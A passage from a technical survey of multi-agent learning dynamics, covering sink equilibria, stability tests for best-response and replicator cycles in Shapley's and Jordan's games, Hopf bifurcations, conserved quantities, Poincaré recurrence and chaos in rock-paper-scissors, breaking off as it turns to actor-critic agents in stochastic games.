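For rules without such a function, their paper left the question open. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if a locally tractable rule converged in every game, P would equal PPAD. This is hard to prove because such a rule might need exponentially many steps, so it would not immediately give a fast algorithm. The usual strategy is to query the supposed rule at a few points and extract an equilibrium from the replies. Biggar and colleagues show that this strategy fails if P differs from PPAD. An adversary can answer every query with tiny steps of a well-known rule that anyone could compute, then produce a convergent rule that agrees with all the answers.

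They conclude that the Nash equilibrium is a poor general prediction of where learning leads, and propose using the attractors of the replicator dynamics instead, along with the share of starting points that leads to each one. They conjecture that, unlike Nash equilibria, these attractors can be found efficiently in every game.

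## Finding cycles that attract play

If no equilibrium attracts nearby play, the strategies usually keep moving, and the next step is to look for a cycle that attracts them. The two classic examples are Shapley's game and James Jordan's three-agent game, which Hart and Mas-Colell used in their impossibility proof. In both games, one can find the cycle from the agents' preferences alone, without solving a differential equation.

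### Two games with a six-step cycle

In Shapley's game, two agents each choose among actions A, B and C. The payoffs below satisfy the relations given in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026). Both agents earn nothing if they choose the same action; otherwise one earns 2 and the other 1. Each cell lists the row agent's payoff first.

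| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| C | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the row agent plays A and the column agent plays B. The row agent earns 2 and is content, but the column agent earns only 1 and would earn 2 with C. Once the column agent switches to C, the row agent's payoff drops to 1, and it does better with B. The agents go on taking turns like this, and after six switches they are back where they began:

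AB → AC → BC → BA → CA → CB → AB

The only equilibrium has both agents playing each action a third of the time. Under replicator dynamics, the eigenvalues there are 0.5 ± 0.29i and −0.5 ± 0.29i, and the positive real part of the first pair makes play spiral outwards. Under fictitious play, the agents cycle through the six profiles in ever longer runs, each eventually about 2.5 times as long as the one before. The latest runs always make up most of the record of past play, so the record never approaches equal thirds.

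Biggar and Shames (2025) point out in *Preference graphs* that Shapley defined the game by the order of each agent's payoffs, not their exact values. Fictitious play fails to converge for any payoffs with the same order.

In Jordan's game (1993), three agents each choose heads (H) or tails (T). An agent earns 1 if its choice differs from the next agent's, and 0 otherwise, where agent 1 comes after agent 3. As calculated above, replicator play spirals away from the only equilibrium.

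### Preference graphs and sink equilibria

A preference graph has one node for each profile, meaning each combination of pure actions. An arrow connects two profiles if they differ in the action of a single agent, and it points to the profile which that agent prefers. In Jordan's game there are eight profiles and twelve arrows:

| Profile (agents 1, 2, 3) | Who gains by switching | Arrows lead to |
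|---|---|---|
| HHH | all three | THH, HTH, HHT |
| TTT | all three | HTT, THT, TTH |
| HHT | agent 1 | THT |
| THT | agent 3 | THH |
| THH | agent 2 | TTH |
| TTH | agent 1 | HTH |
| HTH | agent 3 | HTT |
| HTT | agent 2 | HHT |

From HHH or TTT, any switch leads to one of the other six profiles. Each of those six has a single outgoing arrow, and together these arrows form a closed loop:

HHT → THT → THH → TTH → HTH → HTT → HHT

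These six profiles form a sink equilibrium, a group of profiles that arrows may enter but do not leave. Every profile in the group can be reached from every other by following arrows. A strict equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one profile. The coordination game has two of these, HH and TT. In matching pennies, the arrows cycle through all four profiles, so together the four form a single sink equilibrium.

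Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) show in *Swim till You Sink* that, given the payoff table, the sink equilibria can be found in time almost proportional to the table's size. For each combination of the other agents' actions, their method sorts an agent's own actions by payoff and draws an arrow only from each action to the next better one. This leaves out most of the arrows without changing which profiles can reach which. The table's size is the obstacle in large systems, since thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion profiles. If the game is instead given as a short description of who interacts with whom, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, so researchers expect no efficient general method.

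Sink equilibria are a good guide to where play ends up. Biggar and Shames report that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium. An attractor is a set that draws in all nearby play, including play in which some actions have probability zero. In *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, Biggar and Shames (2023) prove that a zero-sum game has one attractor, which consists of all the mixtures that use only profiles in the game's single sink equilibrium. Changing the payoffs without reversing any arrow leaves this attractor the same.

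In other games, the arrows may not be enough to find what attracts play. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game with three agents and two actions each, in which the sink equilibrium contains seven of the eight profiles, but play that starts nearby can leave it. No arrow leads from the sink equilibrium to the eighth profile. However, agents respond to their average payoff over the mixture, and near the middle of one face of the strategy cube, one agent gains by moving off that face because large gains at some corners outweigh the loss at another. This move gives the eighth profile a positive probability.

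Biggar and Shames also describe Dean Foster and Peyton Young's nine-by-nine game, in which fictitious play from some starting points follows an 18-step cycle outside every sink equilibrium. A search for sink equilibria can therefore miss cycles, and a candidate that is not a sink needs a separate test.

### Testing a candidate cycle

Biggar and Papadimitriou give such a test for any repeating sequence of profiles. They call a sequence stable if play follows it forever from an open set of starting points and the agents' accumulated scores approach the same proportions from every point in that set. The second condition excludes families of neighbouring loops such as those in matching pennies.

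The test uses the running total of what each action would have earned. Under fictitious play, which follows the same paths as best-response dynamics at a different speed, each agent plays the action with the highest total. In Jordan's game, it is enough to track each agent's lead, which is the total for its current action minus the total for the other.

1. Start at HHT, just after agent 2 has switched to heads. Its two totals are equal, so its lead is 0. Let agent 1's lead be g and agent 3's lead be h.
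2. Agent 1 matches agent 2, so tails would earn it 1 more than heads, and its lead shrinks by 1 per unit of time. Agents 2 and 3 both succeed in differing, so their leads grow by 1 per unit of time.
3. After g units of time agent 1's lead is gone, and it switches to tails. Agent 2's lead has grown to g and agent 3's to g + h. Agent 3 now matches agent 1 and is the next to lose its lead.
4. The switch has turned the pair (g, h) into (g + h, g). This is multiplication by the matrix (1, 1; 1, 0), the rule behind the Fibonacci numbers. By symmetry, the other five switches do the same.
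5. A full lap multiplies the pair by the sixth power of this matrix, (13, 8; 8, 5). Its eigenvalues are 9 + 4√5 and 9 − 4√5, or about 17.9 and 0.06.
6. The eigenvector for 17.9 has g about 1.62 times h, with both positive. Agents with leads in this proportion switch in the assumed order and spend a positive time at every profile.

The cycle is stable because one eigenvalue is larger than 1 and all the other eigenvalues, and its eigenvector gives a possible sequence of play. From any starting values, the leads approach the ratio 1.62 and grow about 18-fold per lap. This growth is also why play leaves the equilibrium. When one agent uses up its lead, the other two both add the same amount to theirs.

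For other games, the calculation has the same form but uses larger matrices. Each arrow has a weight equal to the amount the switching agent gains. The time until the switch is the lead of the agent's current action over its next one, divided by this weight. During that time, every action's total grows by its payoff multiplied by the time elapsed. Each arrow has a matrix that performs this update, and the product of the matrices along the sequence gives the update for a full lap. Each matrix has one row for each action of each agent, so the test runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the sequence. The test is inconclusive only in borderline cases, where the eigenvector gives some profile a visit of zero length.

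### The same sequence under two learning rules

The result also holds for replicator dynamics, because Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a sequence is stable under them exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics. A replicator agent's probabilities depend exponentially on its totals, so a lead of 10 leaves the other action with a probability of only about 0.00005, and the agent behaves almost like one that always picks the leading action. The two rules differ noticeably only around the switches. On a stable cycle the leads grow, so the resulting difference in the totals over a lap shrinks towards zero.

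The proof of the converse uses the volume argument from the section on mixed equilibria, which shows that replicator dynamics can't shrink an open set of starting points onto a loop of fixed size. So if a cycle attracts play, the totals must keep growing, and replicator dynamics are then again close to best-response dynamics.

The two dynamics visit the same sequence of profiles, but their strategies behave very differently. Best-response dynamics average over past play, and in Jordan's game they settle on a six-sided limit cycle. Each agent's probability of heads swings between about 0.19 and 0.81, and each lap takes 2.9 units of time. Under the replicator, play moves close to the corners of the cube and runs along the edges between them, staying longer at each corner than at the one before. If one visit to HHT lasts 10 units of time, the next visit to HHT lasts roughly 180 and the one after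 that roughly 3,200. Such a path approaches a heteroclinic cycle, a loop of fixed points and the paths that connect them.

This explains why only best-response dynamics settle on a triangle in the rock-paper-scissors variant from *Evolutionary games on graphs*. For a game of this kind, *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) cites a proof that replicator play approaches the edges of strategy space while its running average approaches the triangle.

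The long visits also cause rounding errors in simulations. After a lap or two, the probability of an unused action can fall below 10⁻⁷⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't distinguish one minus such a number from one, so the simulated agents may stop at a corner that exact replicator dynamics would leave. Simulating the running totals instead of the probabilities avoids this.

### When the arrows alone are enough

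Calculating eigenvalues is unnecessary for a cycle that is itself a sink equilibrium and has more than four steps. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that every such cycle is stable under both rules and is an attractor of the replicator dynamics. Only one agent at a time can gain by switching, and only to one action, so play that has entered the sequence can't leave it. They then compare the lengths of successive visits and show that these grow without limit.

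Both six-step cycles above meet the condition. The cycle in Jordan's game therefore still attracts play however much the payoffs change, as long as no arrow reverses. Earlier proofs covered only special payoffs. The proof in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025), for example, required all the arrows on the cycle to have the same weight.

Abbadi and colleagues give another condition, which also covers sink equilibria that are not cycles. For each pair of one profile inside the set and one outside it, they add up what each agent would gain by switching alone from the inside profile to its action in the outside profile. If this sum is never positive and no arrow leaves the set, the mixtures on the set form an attractor of the replicator dynamics. The proof shows that the total probability of the outside profiles falls whenever play is close to the set.

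In Jordan's game, HHT is inside the cycle and TTT is outside it. At HHT, agent 1 would gain 1 by switching to tails, agent 2 would lose 1, and agent 3 already plays tails, so the sum is 0. The other pairs give 0 or −1, so the condition holds. But neither result makes the other redundant. If agent 2 earned only 0.9 for playing heads against tails, the sum would be +0.1 and the condition would fail, but the theorem about cycles would still apply because the arrows would be unchanged.

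Play may leave a cycle if an arrow leads out of it. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* describes a game with two rock-paper-scissors cycles. Play that starts near the equilibrium spirals towards one of them at first, but at one corner of that cycle the best reply is an action outside it, and play eventually moves to the other cycle, which does attract. A cycle with outgoing arrows may still be stable, but checking this requires the eigenvalue test. Most stable cycles of this type aren't attractors in the strict sense, because they attract an open set of fully mixed starting points but not all nearby points where some actions have probability zero.

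### Why four-step cycles are different

In matching pennies, the agent about to switch has a lead of g and the other agent has a lead of zero. By the time the first agent's lead has fallen to zero, the second agent's lead has grown to exactly g. The size of the lead therefore stays the same from one switch to the next, and the matrix for a full cycle is the identity.

Biggar and Papadimitriou show that no four-step cycle is stable in their sense, whatever its payoffs. Each agent that takes part must switch at least twice to return to its original action, so the cycle involves only two agents with two actions each. The weights of the four arrows cancel over a lap. Play can follow the cycle for ever, but every lead gives its own loop and no loop attracts the others. Under the replicator, these loops are the nested closed orbits of matching pennies. Under best-response dynamics, the leads stay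 the same size while the record of past play gets longer, so their effect on the average shrinks and the average spirals inward.

In a larger game, play stays in a four-step cycle only if no agent gains from an action outside it. An outside action's net gain over one full cycle has the same sign as its gain at the mixed equilibrium of the cycle's four action profiles. The cycle therefore persists exactly when that mixed equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

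When one agent has two actions and the other has any number, fictitious play leads from almost every starting point to a pure equilibrium or a four-step cycle. The preference graphs of these games can contain longer cycles, but none of them is stable. Biggar and Shames prove that Shapley's game has the smallest two-player preference graph with neither a pure equilibrium nor a four-step cycle. If any number of agents is allowed, the smallest such graph is that of Jordan's game, which has eight profiles, compared with nine in Shapley's.

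### Finding the candidates

The eigenvalue test can only check a given sequence. A game can contain an enormous number of cycles. A stable sequence may also visit the same profile more than once per lap, so its length has no obvious limit. Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open whether finding a stable cycle, or deciding whether one exists, is tractable. They conjecture that in two-player games the agents on a stable cycle always take turns switching. If true, this would rule out many candidates.

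One can first check whether any sink equilibrium is a simple cycle. The next step is to simulate best-response dynamics from many random starting points and apply the eigenvalue test to any sequence that repeats. This finds cycles that attract a reasonable share of the starting points, but it can miss those with small basins of attraction.

### Smooth cycles and the Hopf bifurcation

The replicator cycles described so far slow down without limit. Exploration or mutation can instead produce a smooth limit cycle with a fixed period that stays away from the corners. Such cycles often begin at a Hopf bifurcation, where a changing parameter moves the real parts of a pair of complex eigenvalues at a fixed point from negative to positive, while no other eigenvalue has a real part of zero. The fixed point then stops attracting play. If the bifurcation is supercritical, a small stable loop appears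 around the fixed point, and its width at first grows as the square root of the parameter's distance from the critical value. If it is subcritical, an unstable loop surrounds the fixed point before the critical value and shrinks onto it as the parameter approaches that value. The bifurcation is supercritical when the first Lyapunov coefficient is negative. Calculating this coefficient requires second and third derivatives, so the eigenvalues alone don't determine which case occurs.

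Pais, Caicedo-Núñez and Leonard, in *Hopf Bifurcations and Limit Cycles in Evolutionary Network Dynamics*, study the replicator-mutator equation, which describes a large population whose members sometimes change strategy at random:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ qⱼᵢ − xᵢ φ

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's payoff, φ is the average payoff, and qⱼᵢ is the probability that a copy of strategy j turns into strategy i. In one application the strategies are grammars, and mutations are the mistakes children make when learning a language.

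Their simplest example has three strategies in a ring. A strategy earns 1 against itself, 0.2 against the next strategy in the ring and 0 against the remaining one. A copy changes into the next strategy with probability μ. At the even mixture, the critical eigenvalues have real part 0.3 − μ, so the Hopf bifurcation occurs at μ = 0.3.

- Above 0.3, the population settles at the even mixture.
- Between about 0.212 and 0.3, it settles on a stable limit cycle on which the three strategies take turns at being the most common. Near 0.3 a lap takes about 42 units of time.
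- Below 0.212, one strategy dominates, and the starting point determines which.

The cycle depends on the direction of the ring. If each strategy earned the same against both of the others, the eigenvalues would be real and no Hopf bifurcation would occur. With more strategies, several Hopf bifurcations can occur, and some are subcritical. Pais and colleagues arranged six strategies in two separate rings of three and found two stable limit cycles, each dominated by the strategies of one ring. In simulations with twenty strategies and random payoffs, they often saw oscillations at intermediate mutation rates.

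In Jordan's game, exploration plays a similar role to mutation. Under Q-learning dynamics the critical eigenvalues at the equilibrium are 1/4 − T ± 0.43i, so the threshold T = 1/4 found earlier is a supercritical Hopf bifurcation. Just below it, play settles on a small loop that takes about 14.5 units of time per lap. As T falls, the loop widens towards the six corners and each lap takes longer. At any fixed T > 0, however, laps don't keep getting longer, because exploring agents forget old rewards and so can't build up ever larger leads. For small T, a lap takes about 2.9/T units of time, or 290 at T = 0.01.

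### Fast learning in two-by-two games

Kianercy and Galstyan proved that smooth Q-learning with two agents and two actions each has no limit cycles at any positive T. But Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, 2017) find limit cycles and chaos in such games when agents learn in rounds and update quickly. They use experience-weighted attraction, a family of learning rules that includes reinforcement learning and several forms of fictitious play. In its basic version, agents learn the average payoffs before each update, and the rule is equivalent to Q-learning in rounds, with learning rate α and exploration rate T.

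Four payoff comparisons determine the type of game, one for each agent against each action of the other. They can come out in sixteen ways, which fall into three classes:

| Class | Orderings | Equilibria | Long-run play with little exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-solvable, such as the prisoner's dilemma | 12 | one pure | settles near it |
| Coordination and anticoordination | 2 | two pure, one mixed | settles near a pure one |
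| Discoordination, such as matching pennies | 2 | one mixed | can cycle or become chaotic |

Only discoordination games have a cycle of best replies, the same four-step cycle as in the preference graph of matching pennies. If agents explore a lot, play in all three classes settles at a mixture that may be far from any Nash equilibrium.

For discoordination games whose equilibrium is the even mixture and in which the two agents have equal and opposite incentives to match, their stability condition amounts to

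T ≥ A √(α/(2 − α))

The number A measures the strength of the incentive to match and equals 1 in matching pennies. In that game, agents with a learning rate α of 0.1 settle if T is at least about 0.23. Below this value they keep cycling, because each update is large enough to carry them past the point where they should have turned. The threshold disappears as α approaches zero, which agrees with Kianercy and Galstyan's result. Standard fictitious play corresponds to this limit because each new round counts for less and less, and it converges in these games. At the other extreme, agents with α = 1 and very small T respond only to the last round and cycle forever.

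Chaos is most common in games where one action matters more than the other. Pangallo and colleagues simulated a game in which one agent pays the other 11.8 if both choose their first action, 1.8 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. With α = 0.7, play settled when T was above about 1.4. Below about 0.9, ranges of T that produced limit cycles alternated with ranges that produced chaos.

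If all the payoffs in a two-by-two game are random and independent, one game in eight is a discoordination game, and the share rises when one agent's gain tends to be the other's loss. Pangallo and colleagues suspect that fixed points may become unstable more often in games with more actions, which would fit earlier simulations in which cycles and chaos filled a large part of the parameter range.

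## Using conserved quantities to predict periodic, quasi-periodic and chaotic play

In some games, neither an equilibrium nor a cycle attracts play. Matching pennies under replicator dynamics is the simplest example. Analysts can then look for a conserved quantity, a function of the agents' strategies that stays constant along each path of play. Finding one can rule out convergence without the need to solve the equations. The number of conserved quantities also helps to predict whether play repeats exactly, winds around a torus or can become chaotic.

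### Checking the loops in matching pennies

For matching pennies, one such function is the logarithm of the constant product mentioned earlier:

C = ln x + ln(1 − x) + ln y + ln(1 − y)

The derivative of ln x + ln(1 − x) with respect to x is (1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)). Multiplying it by dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1) cancels the factor x(1 − x), so the first two terms of C change at the rate −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1). The second agent's equation has the opposite sign, so the last two terms change at the rate +2(2x − 1)(2y − 1). The two rates add up to zero, so C stays constant.

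C is highest at the centre of the square, where it equals about −2.77, and falls to minus infinity at the edges. A path that starts at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5 keeps C at ln 0.04, or about −3.22, so it can reach neither the centre nor an edge. The points with this value form a single closed curve around the centre. No fixed point lies on the curve, so play can't stop and must go all the way round. The same reasoning applies to every other starting point inside the square except the centre.

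Play can settle even when a quantity is conserved. The coordination game, in which both agents win by matching, conserves ln x + ln(1 − x) − ln y − ln(1 − y), but almost every path in it ends at a corner. Play follows the level curves of this quantity, which run into the corners. One therefore has to check both that the quantity is constant and that its level curves stay away from places where play could stop.

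### The same argument for larger zero-sum games

In larger zero-sum games, the conserved quantity is the divergence D(p‖x) from the earlier proof that Q-learning settles. Here p is a Nash equilibrium, and it must be interior, meaning that it gives every action positive probability. Under replicator dynamics, each agent's part of D changes at the rate

r̄ − Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ

This is what the agent earns now, minus what its equilibrium mixture would earn against the others' current play. With two agents, both terms cancel:

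- The agents' current earnings add up to zero because the game is zero-sum.
- At an interior equilibrium, the second agent is indifferent between all its actions. The first agent's equilibrium mixture therefore earns the same amount v whatever the second agent does. By the same reasoning, the second agent's equilibrium mixture always earns −v.

Sato and colleagues divide each agent's part of D by that agent's learning speed, which keeps D constant even if one agent learns faster than the other. Mertikopoulos and colleagues find a corresponding conserved quantity for all follow-the-regularised-leader rules, even when the agents use different ones. Their result also covers networks of agents who play zero-sum games with their neighbours, and games that become constant-sum after rescaling each agent's payoffs.

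### Why play keeps coming back

A constant D confines play to a curve in matching pennies, but the joint state in rock-paper-scissors has four dimensions, so play can still move on a three-dimensional surface. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that play returns close to its starting point by using a theorem that Henri Poincaré published in 1890 in his work on three bodies moving under gravity. The argument has five steps.

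1. Describe each agent by its score differences, the running payoff total of each action minus that of one benchmark action. These differences determine the agent's mixed strategy.
2. As the earlier argument about mixed equilibria showed, a region of states can change its shape but not its volume.
3. The differences stay bounded. If one of them grew without limit, some action's probability would approach zero and D would grow without limit too, but D is constant.
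4. Take any small region of starting states, and let N be the part of it from which play never returns to the region, with a check after every unit of time. Follow N forward. Its images at different times can't overlap. If the images after three and five units shared a state, tracing play back by three units would show that some path from N had returned to N after two.
5. These images are infinitely many, have equal volumes and fit into a bounded space without overlapping. Their volume must therefore be zero, so almost every state in the region does return to it. Since the region can be as small as one likes, almost every path comes back arbitrarily close to its start, again and again.

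This property is called Poincaré recurrence. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) illustrates step 2 with a single population that plays rock-paper-scissors against itself. The example starts with a small square of initial states. By time 225 the square has stretched into a long, thin spiral, because different loops take different times to complete, but its area has not changed.

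The theorem does not bound how long a return takes, and because it covers only "almost every" start, it can leave out cases of practical interest. For example, two agents that start rock-paper-scissors with identical strategies will always have identical strategies. These symmetric starts have zero volume among all possible starts, so the theorem for two agents does not cover them. Boone and Piliouras treat the pair as one population and prove that a zero-sum game within one population is recurrent under replicator dynamics exactly when it has an interior equilibrium.

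Agents can learn well by a common standard, low regret, even if their play never settles. An agent's regret is the average amount by which its best single action, chosen in hindsight, would have outperformed its actual play. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret under these rules shrinks at least as fast as 1/t whatever the other agents do, so low regret is not evidence that play has settled. For a replicator agent that starts by playing each of two actions with equal probability, regret is at most (ln 2)/t, or about 0.007 after 100 units of time.

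### What fails without an interior equilibrium

Suppose the first agent in matching pennies can also pass, in which case it loses half a point and the second agent gains half a point. At equilibrium, the first agent never passes. If it currently passes with probability z, the second agent's equilibrium mixture gains z/2 on average from these passes, so the terms no longer cancel, and D changes at the rate −z/2.

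D therefore falls as long as the first agent sometimes passes. The probability of passing, relative to the probabilities of heads and tails, decays as exp(−t/2). As passing disappears, D levels off and the agents cycle as they would in the ordinary game of heads and tails.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that the same happens in every two-player zero-sum game without an interior equilibrium. Actions that appear in no equilibrium die out, and play keeps moving among mixtures of the remaining actions. Play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure. They leave open the case of networks with more than two agents and no interior equilibrium.

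### Energy in games

Physicists describe systems that conserve energy, such as a mass on a spring or a planet in orbit, by Hamilton's equations. A function H of position q and momentum p, usually the energy, determines the whole motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Matching pennies takes this form if one describes each agent by its log-odds of playing heads, u = ln(x/(1 − x)) for the first agent and v = ln(y/(1 − y)) for the second. The replicator equations become

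du/dt = 2 tanh(v/2), dv/dt = −2 tanh(u/2)

These are Hamilton's equations with u as position, v as momentum and

H = 4 ln cosh(u/2) + 4 ln cosh(v/2)

H is four times the divergence D. Near the equilibrium, H is approximately (u² + v²)/2, the energy of a mass on a spring. The first agent's lean towards heads corresponds to the stretch of the spring, and the second agent's lean corresponds to the speed of the mass. The mass overshoots its resting point because it is moving fastest there. Similarly, the first agent's probability of heads changes fastest as it passes one half, because the second agent's probability is then furthest from one half.

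Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, prove that this holds for the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family and for zero-sum networks of any size. They define an agent's position as its cumulative strategy and its momentum as its cumulative payoffs. They also show that play starting away from an interior equilibrium stays at least some fixed distance from it. But Hamiltonian form alone does not imply circling. Almost every two-agent, two-action game has this form, including coordination games, where H is a difference of two terms instead of a sum and both terms can grow together without limit.

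The balance is exact only in continuous time. An algorithm that takes finite steps moves along the tangent to its orbit, so it drifts outwards. Sato and colleagues avoided this drift in their simulations by using a symplectic integrator, a numerical method designed for Hamiltonian systems.

### Building a torus from two pairs

The simplest quasi-periodic orbit needs only two independent games of matching pennies, with one pair of agents playing for stakes of 1 and another pair for stakes of √2. The higher stakes multiply all the rates of change by √2 but don't change the shape of the loops. Near the equilibrium, the first pair completes a loop in 2π (about 6.28) units of time and the second pair in about 4.44.

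The joint state of the four agents has four dimensions. Each pair conserves its own C, which confines the joint state to a two-dimensional surface. Each point on this surface has two angles, one for each pair's progress around its loop, so the surface is a torus.

If both pairs start on loops of the same shape, the ratio of their speeds is exactly √2. After n laps of the first pair, the second has completed n√2 laps. Since √2 is irrational, this is never a whole number, and the four agents never return to exactly the same joint state. They do come close:

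| Laps of the first pair | Laps of the second pair | Distance from a whole lap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.071 | 0.071 |
| 12 | 16.971 | 0.029 |
| 29 | 41.012 | 0.012 |
| 70 | 98.995 | 0.005 |

This is Poincaré recurrence without periodicity. An observer who watched only one pair would see a perfectly regular cycle.

Equal stakes usually produce a torus too, because larger loops take longer. The loop through x = 0.8 and y = 0.5 takes about 7.0 units of time instead of 6.28. If the pairs start on different loops, their periods differ, and the joint path closes only in the exceptional case that the ratio of the periods is rational.

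### Counting the conserved quantities

Recurrent play may or may not be periodic. But if the number of independent conserved quantities is one less than the number of dimensions, play can only move along a curve.

A large population has four types, A, B, C and D, arranged in a ring. Each type wins a point from the next one and loses a point to the previous one, while opposite types tie. Their shares of the population are a, b, c and d. Under replicator dynamics, ln a grows at the rate b − d and ln c at the rate d − b, so the product ac stays constant. Likewise, bd stays constant. Because the four shares add up to one, the state has three dimensions, and the two conserved quantities confine each path to a curve. Every path away from the equilibria is a closed loop.

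Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026), in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, prove this for all such four-strategy games in which no strategy dies out. Each loop is stable, meaning that nearby play stays on a nearby loop, but no loop attracts play. They also give a test for whether all four strategies survive. The determinant of the payoff matrix must be zero, and the graph of which strategy beats which must contain a cycle.

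A determinant of exactly zero is a coincidence, and small changes to the payoffs make it nonzero. For example, if A wins 1.1 points from B instead of 1, and B loses 1.1, then ac rises and bd falls. B and D die out, leaving A and C in a fixed proportion because they tie with each other.

In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) connect the number of rhythms to the structure of the payoffs. They write any symmetric zero-sum game as a sum of simple "disc games", in which each strategy is a point in a plane. Replicator dynamics then become a set of coupled oscillators. Rock-paper-scissors and the ring of four each need only one disc, which fits their simple loops. A five-action version of rock-paper-scissors, in which each action beats two others, needs two discs. Near its equilibrium, a single population has two rhythms, with periods of about 10.2 and 43.2 units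 of time. The ratio of these periods is 2 + √5, which is irrational, so even this small game combines rhythms with no common period.

### Rock-paper-scissors with payoffs for ties

When two separate agents play rock-paper-scissors, the dynamics have four dimensions and D is only one conserved quantity. A second would confine play to tori, but whether it exists depends on the payoffs for ties. Sato and Crutchfield credit the discovery of chaos in this game to 2002 work by Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer.

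Let a tie pay a to the first agent and b to the second. The equilibrium remains at equal thirds, and putting these payoffs into the formula for D gives

dD/dt = (a + b)(P − 1/3)

where P is the current probability of a tie. D is constant whenever a and b are opposite, since the game is then zero-sum.

When a tie gives both agents a payoff of zero, simulations show only tori, which suggests a second conserved quantity. When a tie gives one agent 0.5 and the other −0.5, D is still constant, but some of the tori break up. Sato and colleagues recorded where each path crossed a fixed surface. The crossing points form closed curves if the path lies on a torus and scatter over an area if the path is chaotic. Both patterns appeared in the same game at the same value of D.

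They also calculated Lyapunov exponents for six starting points, all with D at about 0.744. At each successive starting point, the first agent plays rock more often and paper less often, while the second plays paper more often and scissors less often.

| Initial probability of rock | Largest exponent, ties pay 0 | Largest exponent, ties pay 0.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0009 | 0.0364 |
| 0.06 | 0.0006 | 0.0415 |
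| 0.07 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| 0.08 | 0.0006 | 0.0263 |
| 0.09 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |

On a torus the true value is zero, and numbers below 0.001 are as close to zero as these simulations came. With tie payoffs, three of the six paths are chaotic. Play is chaotic at 0.06 and 0.08 but regular at 0.07 and 0.09, so a small error in measuring the starting point can lead to predicting the wrong type of motion.

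An exponent of 0.0364 means that a small difference between two paths grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 27 units of time. A lap near the equilibrium takes about 10.5 units. A difference of one in a million therefore takes about 380 units, or 36 laps, to become as large as the strategies, so chaotic play in this game is predictable for dozens of laps.

Each path has four exponents, one for each dimension. In the chaotic cases, two are close to zero and the smallest is the negative of the largest. The four exponents add up to zero because volume in payoff space stays the same, so stretching in one direction requires equal squeezing in another.

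### When the tie payoffs don't cancel

If a + b is not zero, D can drift. Volume in payoff space is still constant, but nothing keeps the score differences bounded, so the recurrence argument fails at step 3. Sato and colleagues simulated two such games. In both, D eventually kept rising and the agents moved towards nearly pure strategies.

With tie payoffs of −0.1 and 0.05, play approached a six-step cycle in which the agents take turns winning. With 0.1 and −0.05, play also moved towards the corners but visited them in an irregular order, and this chaotic approach never ended. The formula for dD/dt may explain the difference. When a + b is negative, D rises while ties are rare, as they are on the six-step cycle, but when a + b is positive, D rises only while ties are common. At a tie, both agents can gain by switching, so tiny differences can decide who moves first and where play goes next.

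When agents forget old rewards at rates T₁ and T₂, volume in payoff space shrinks at the rate 2(T₁ + T₂), and play can approach an attractor. Calculating the eigenvalues shows that the centre attracts play if the average of the two rates is more than roughly one sixth of |a + b|. Forgetting therefore always leads play to the centre when a + b is zero, but not always when the payoffs are further from zero-sum.

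For tie payoffs of 0.5 and −0.3, the threshold for the average rate is about 0.033. Sato and colleagues set T₂ to 0.01 and lowered T₁:

| T₁ | Long-run play |
|---|---|
| above 0.055 | settles at the centre |
| 0.025 and 0.021 | limit cycle |
| 0.0198 | chaotic attractor |

The limit cycle becomes chaotic through period doubling, in which the loop splits repeatedly and each split doubles the number of laps play takes to repeat itself. Among forgetting agents, chaos appeared only when a + b was positive. At T₁ = 0.01, play took about 10⁸ units of time to reach its chaotic attractor, so even a very long simulation may end before play gets there.

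A third agent can add a second direction of instability. In a three-agent version with tie payoffs of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6 and all forgetting rates at 0.01, Sato and colleagues found two positive Lyapunov exponents, 0.0452 and 0.0065. All six exponents add up to −0.06, which is exactly the rate at which forgetting shrinks the volume. Nearby paths on the attractor can diverge even while volume shrinks steadily, so volume contraction alone does not prove that learning settles.

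### Agents that plan for the future

So far, each round has been independent of the previous ones. In a stochastic game, the agents' actions also determine which game they play next. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) studies such games with actor-critic agents. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic estimates the future reward to expect in each situation, and the actor makes actions more likely if they turn out better than that estimate and less likely if they turn out worse.

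A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agents value future rewards. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 0.95 a reward ten rounds away counts for about 60% of its value. The algorithm can also include entropy regularisation, a bonus of strength η for keeping the strategy random.

Geng and colleagues assume that the agents collect many observations before each update and that the critic learns much faster than the actor. Under these assumptions, the agents follow the Q-learning dynamics with η in place of T, except that an action's reward also includes the discounted value of the situation it leads to. Each agent has a separate mixed strategy for every situation.

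**Matching pennies in two situations.** In the first situation, the first agent earns a point if the coins match and the second agent earns a point if they differ. In the second situation, the roles are reversed. Whenever the first agent shows heads, play moves to the other situation. With two agents and two situations, the joint state has four dimensions. Without entropy regularisation, Geng and colleagues find three kinds of motion:

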